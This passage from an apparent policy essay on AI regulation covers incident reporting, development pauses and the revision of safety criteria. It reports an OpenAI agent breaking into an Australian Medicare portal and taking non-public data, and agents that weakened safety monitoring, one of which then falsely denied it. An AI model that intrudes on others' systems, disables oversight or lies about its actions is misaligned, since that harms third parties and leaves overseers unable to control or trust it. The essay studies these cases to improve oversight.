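An AI developer could use such a plan for routine changes, such as a cheaper version of an approved model or a new filter. It would work poorly for a new generation of models, because the plan has to describe the change in advance and nobody can list all the abilities a larger model will have. A sensible plan would therefore specify which results cancel the advance approval, such as crossing a capability threshold.

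### What incident reports miss

Monitoring after release can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for, as confidential reporting does in aviation, but it depends on somebody noticing an incident and telling the right people. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. The company found these cases by searching its own records, so they show that such incidents happen but cannot reliably show how often.

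The best-documented case is the breach of a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the safeguards of public models broke into a portal for Medicare statistics while researching medical spending, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

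| Step | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team records the breach | 19 June to 12 August, at the latest | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
| The news reaches the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports Anthony Albanese's complaint about how long disclosure took. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

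Current AI laws would probably not have required a report of the stolen health statistics. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, but the definition mostly requires death, injury or the start of a catastrophe. The EU's definition of a serious incident also depends on serious harm. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline doesn't take effect until January 2027. Australia had no reporting duty for AI developers, and OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company would support one, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

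Another incident that OpenAI disclosed is harder to classify under SB 53. ABC News reported that on 20 October the company described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, one of which then falsely denied doing so. SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence. The developer is the first to judge whether an incident qualifies, and if it decides that one doesn't, the state may never hear of it.

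A better definition would have shortened only part of the Medicare delay. If SB 53's deadline had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it did. But no reporting deadline would have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach. To detect breaches sooner, developers need to monitor their agents as they work. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had added monitoring that lets staff intervene immediately and stop training. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* describes this as part of an effort to restore confidence.

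It would make sense to base the reporting duty on what the agent did, so that any unauthorised entry into someone else's system counts, even if the damage is small. This rule would most likely fail by producing too many minor reports, or by leading companies to search less carefully because what they find may embarrass them. Microsoft proposes to separate mandatory reports of critical incidents from protected sharing of near misses, much as aviation does. A break-in at a government agency belongs in the mandatory group, and the agency should hear about it within days. If an agent tried to enter a system, was blocked and gave up, that could count as a near miss.

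### Slowing down until the rules catch up

If governments can't write criteria faster, they could slow AI development or releases until the criteria are ready. When horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow a hundredfold during a two-year standards process. Finishing the standard in one year would cut that growth to tenfold, and so would halving the rate of progress.

Proposals differ mainly in what would trigger the slowdown. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked all laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no major laboratory did. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The magazine Reason argues that the bill would criminalise AI already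 in use.

Other proposals depend on what models can do. Microsoft wants legal limits on AI research that tighten as the research becomes more autonomous, but leave research directed by people mostly free. Amodei would let the government block individual models now, and says that much stricter measures may be needed if AI becomes like nuclear material that could be made into weapons. He also worries that current policy is at least a year behind, which amounts to a tenfold increase at the current doubling time.

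A slowdown could also depend on how many models testers can handle. If a government team can properly evaluate twelve major models a year, developers could release no more than twelve until the team hires more staff. That limit is easy to check, and there is a clear way to end it. But it gives officials who dislike AI a reason not to hire, so a legislature would have to guarantee the funding for staff.

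The usual objection is that rivals, especially in other countries, would carry on. This is a serious problem for a single company. It is a smaller one for a government that covers all of its companies, but it remains unless there is an agreement that other governments can verify. Supporters can reply that much frontier development needs large, visible data centres, which are easier to count than microbiology laboratories. Counting them helps less if developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

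Delay also harms people, such as patients who would have benefited from a drug that AI helped to find. A pause limited to the most dangerous capabilities would do less harm than a general one. If companies keep buying chips and improving their methods during a six-month pause in training, their next models may make up much of the lost ground at once. Even if they didn't, pausing for six months of a two-year process would reduce the growth from a hundredfold to about 32-fold, which is still a lot for a standard to keep up with.

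A pause is much more useful if people use it to finish something specific. During the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, researchers had a meeting to prepare for and guidelines to write, and they knew roughly what would let them resume. A pause that covered only releases would still let companies use stronger models internally, and those models could speed up the research that the pause was meant to slow.

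### Telling a correction from a retreat

Frequent revision gives companies and governments more chances to weaken a rule quietly. The invented fraud example, in which a tolerated loss of $120 million a year allowed a success rate of 6 percent, shows one way to tell a weakened rule from a legitimate update.

Suppose police records later show 100 attempts a year instead of 200. The highest tolerable success rate then rises to 12 percent. This makes the test easier for developers to pass, but it is a correction, because the tolerated loss is still $120 million and anyone can check the police records. Raising the tolerated loss to $150 million would instead mean accepting more harm. That might be justified, for instance if the model saved businesses far more than it cost them, but the people who accepted the first figure should have to approve the second.

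The NIH's relaxation of its DNA guidelines looks mostly like a correction. Researchers had run experiments that could have shown the danger to be greater than expected, but the results suggested it was smaller, and the NIH then loosened the guidelines. By contrast, Anthropic gave practical reasons for replacing exact testing rules with general ones, but no evidence that the danger had fallen.

The EU's postponement is harder to classify. It leaves the duties mostly intact, and the missing standards were a real obstacle. But legislators had no evidence that high-risk systems had become safer. The act also generally exempts systems already on sale when the duties begin, unless their makers change the design significantly. Some systems sold during the extra months may therefore never have to meet the requirements, so the delay relaxes the criteria for them.

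Regulators could make such disputes easier to settle by publishing each criterion with the evidence that would lead them to tighten or relax it. In the fraud example, they could announce that they will adjust the permitted success rate each quarter based on the police figures, while the $120 million stays fixed until a public vote changes it.
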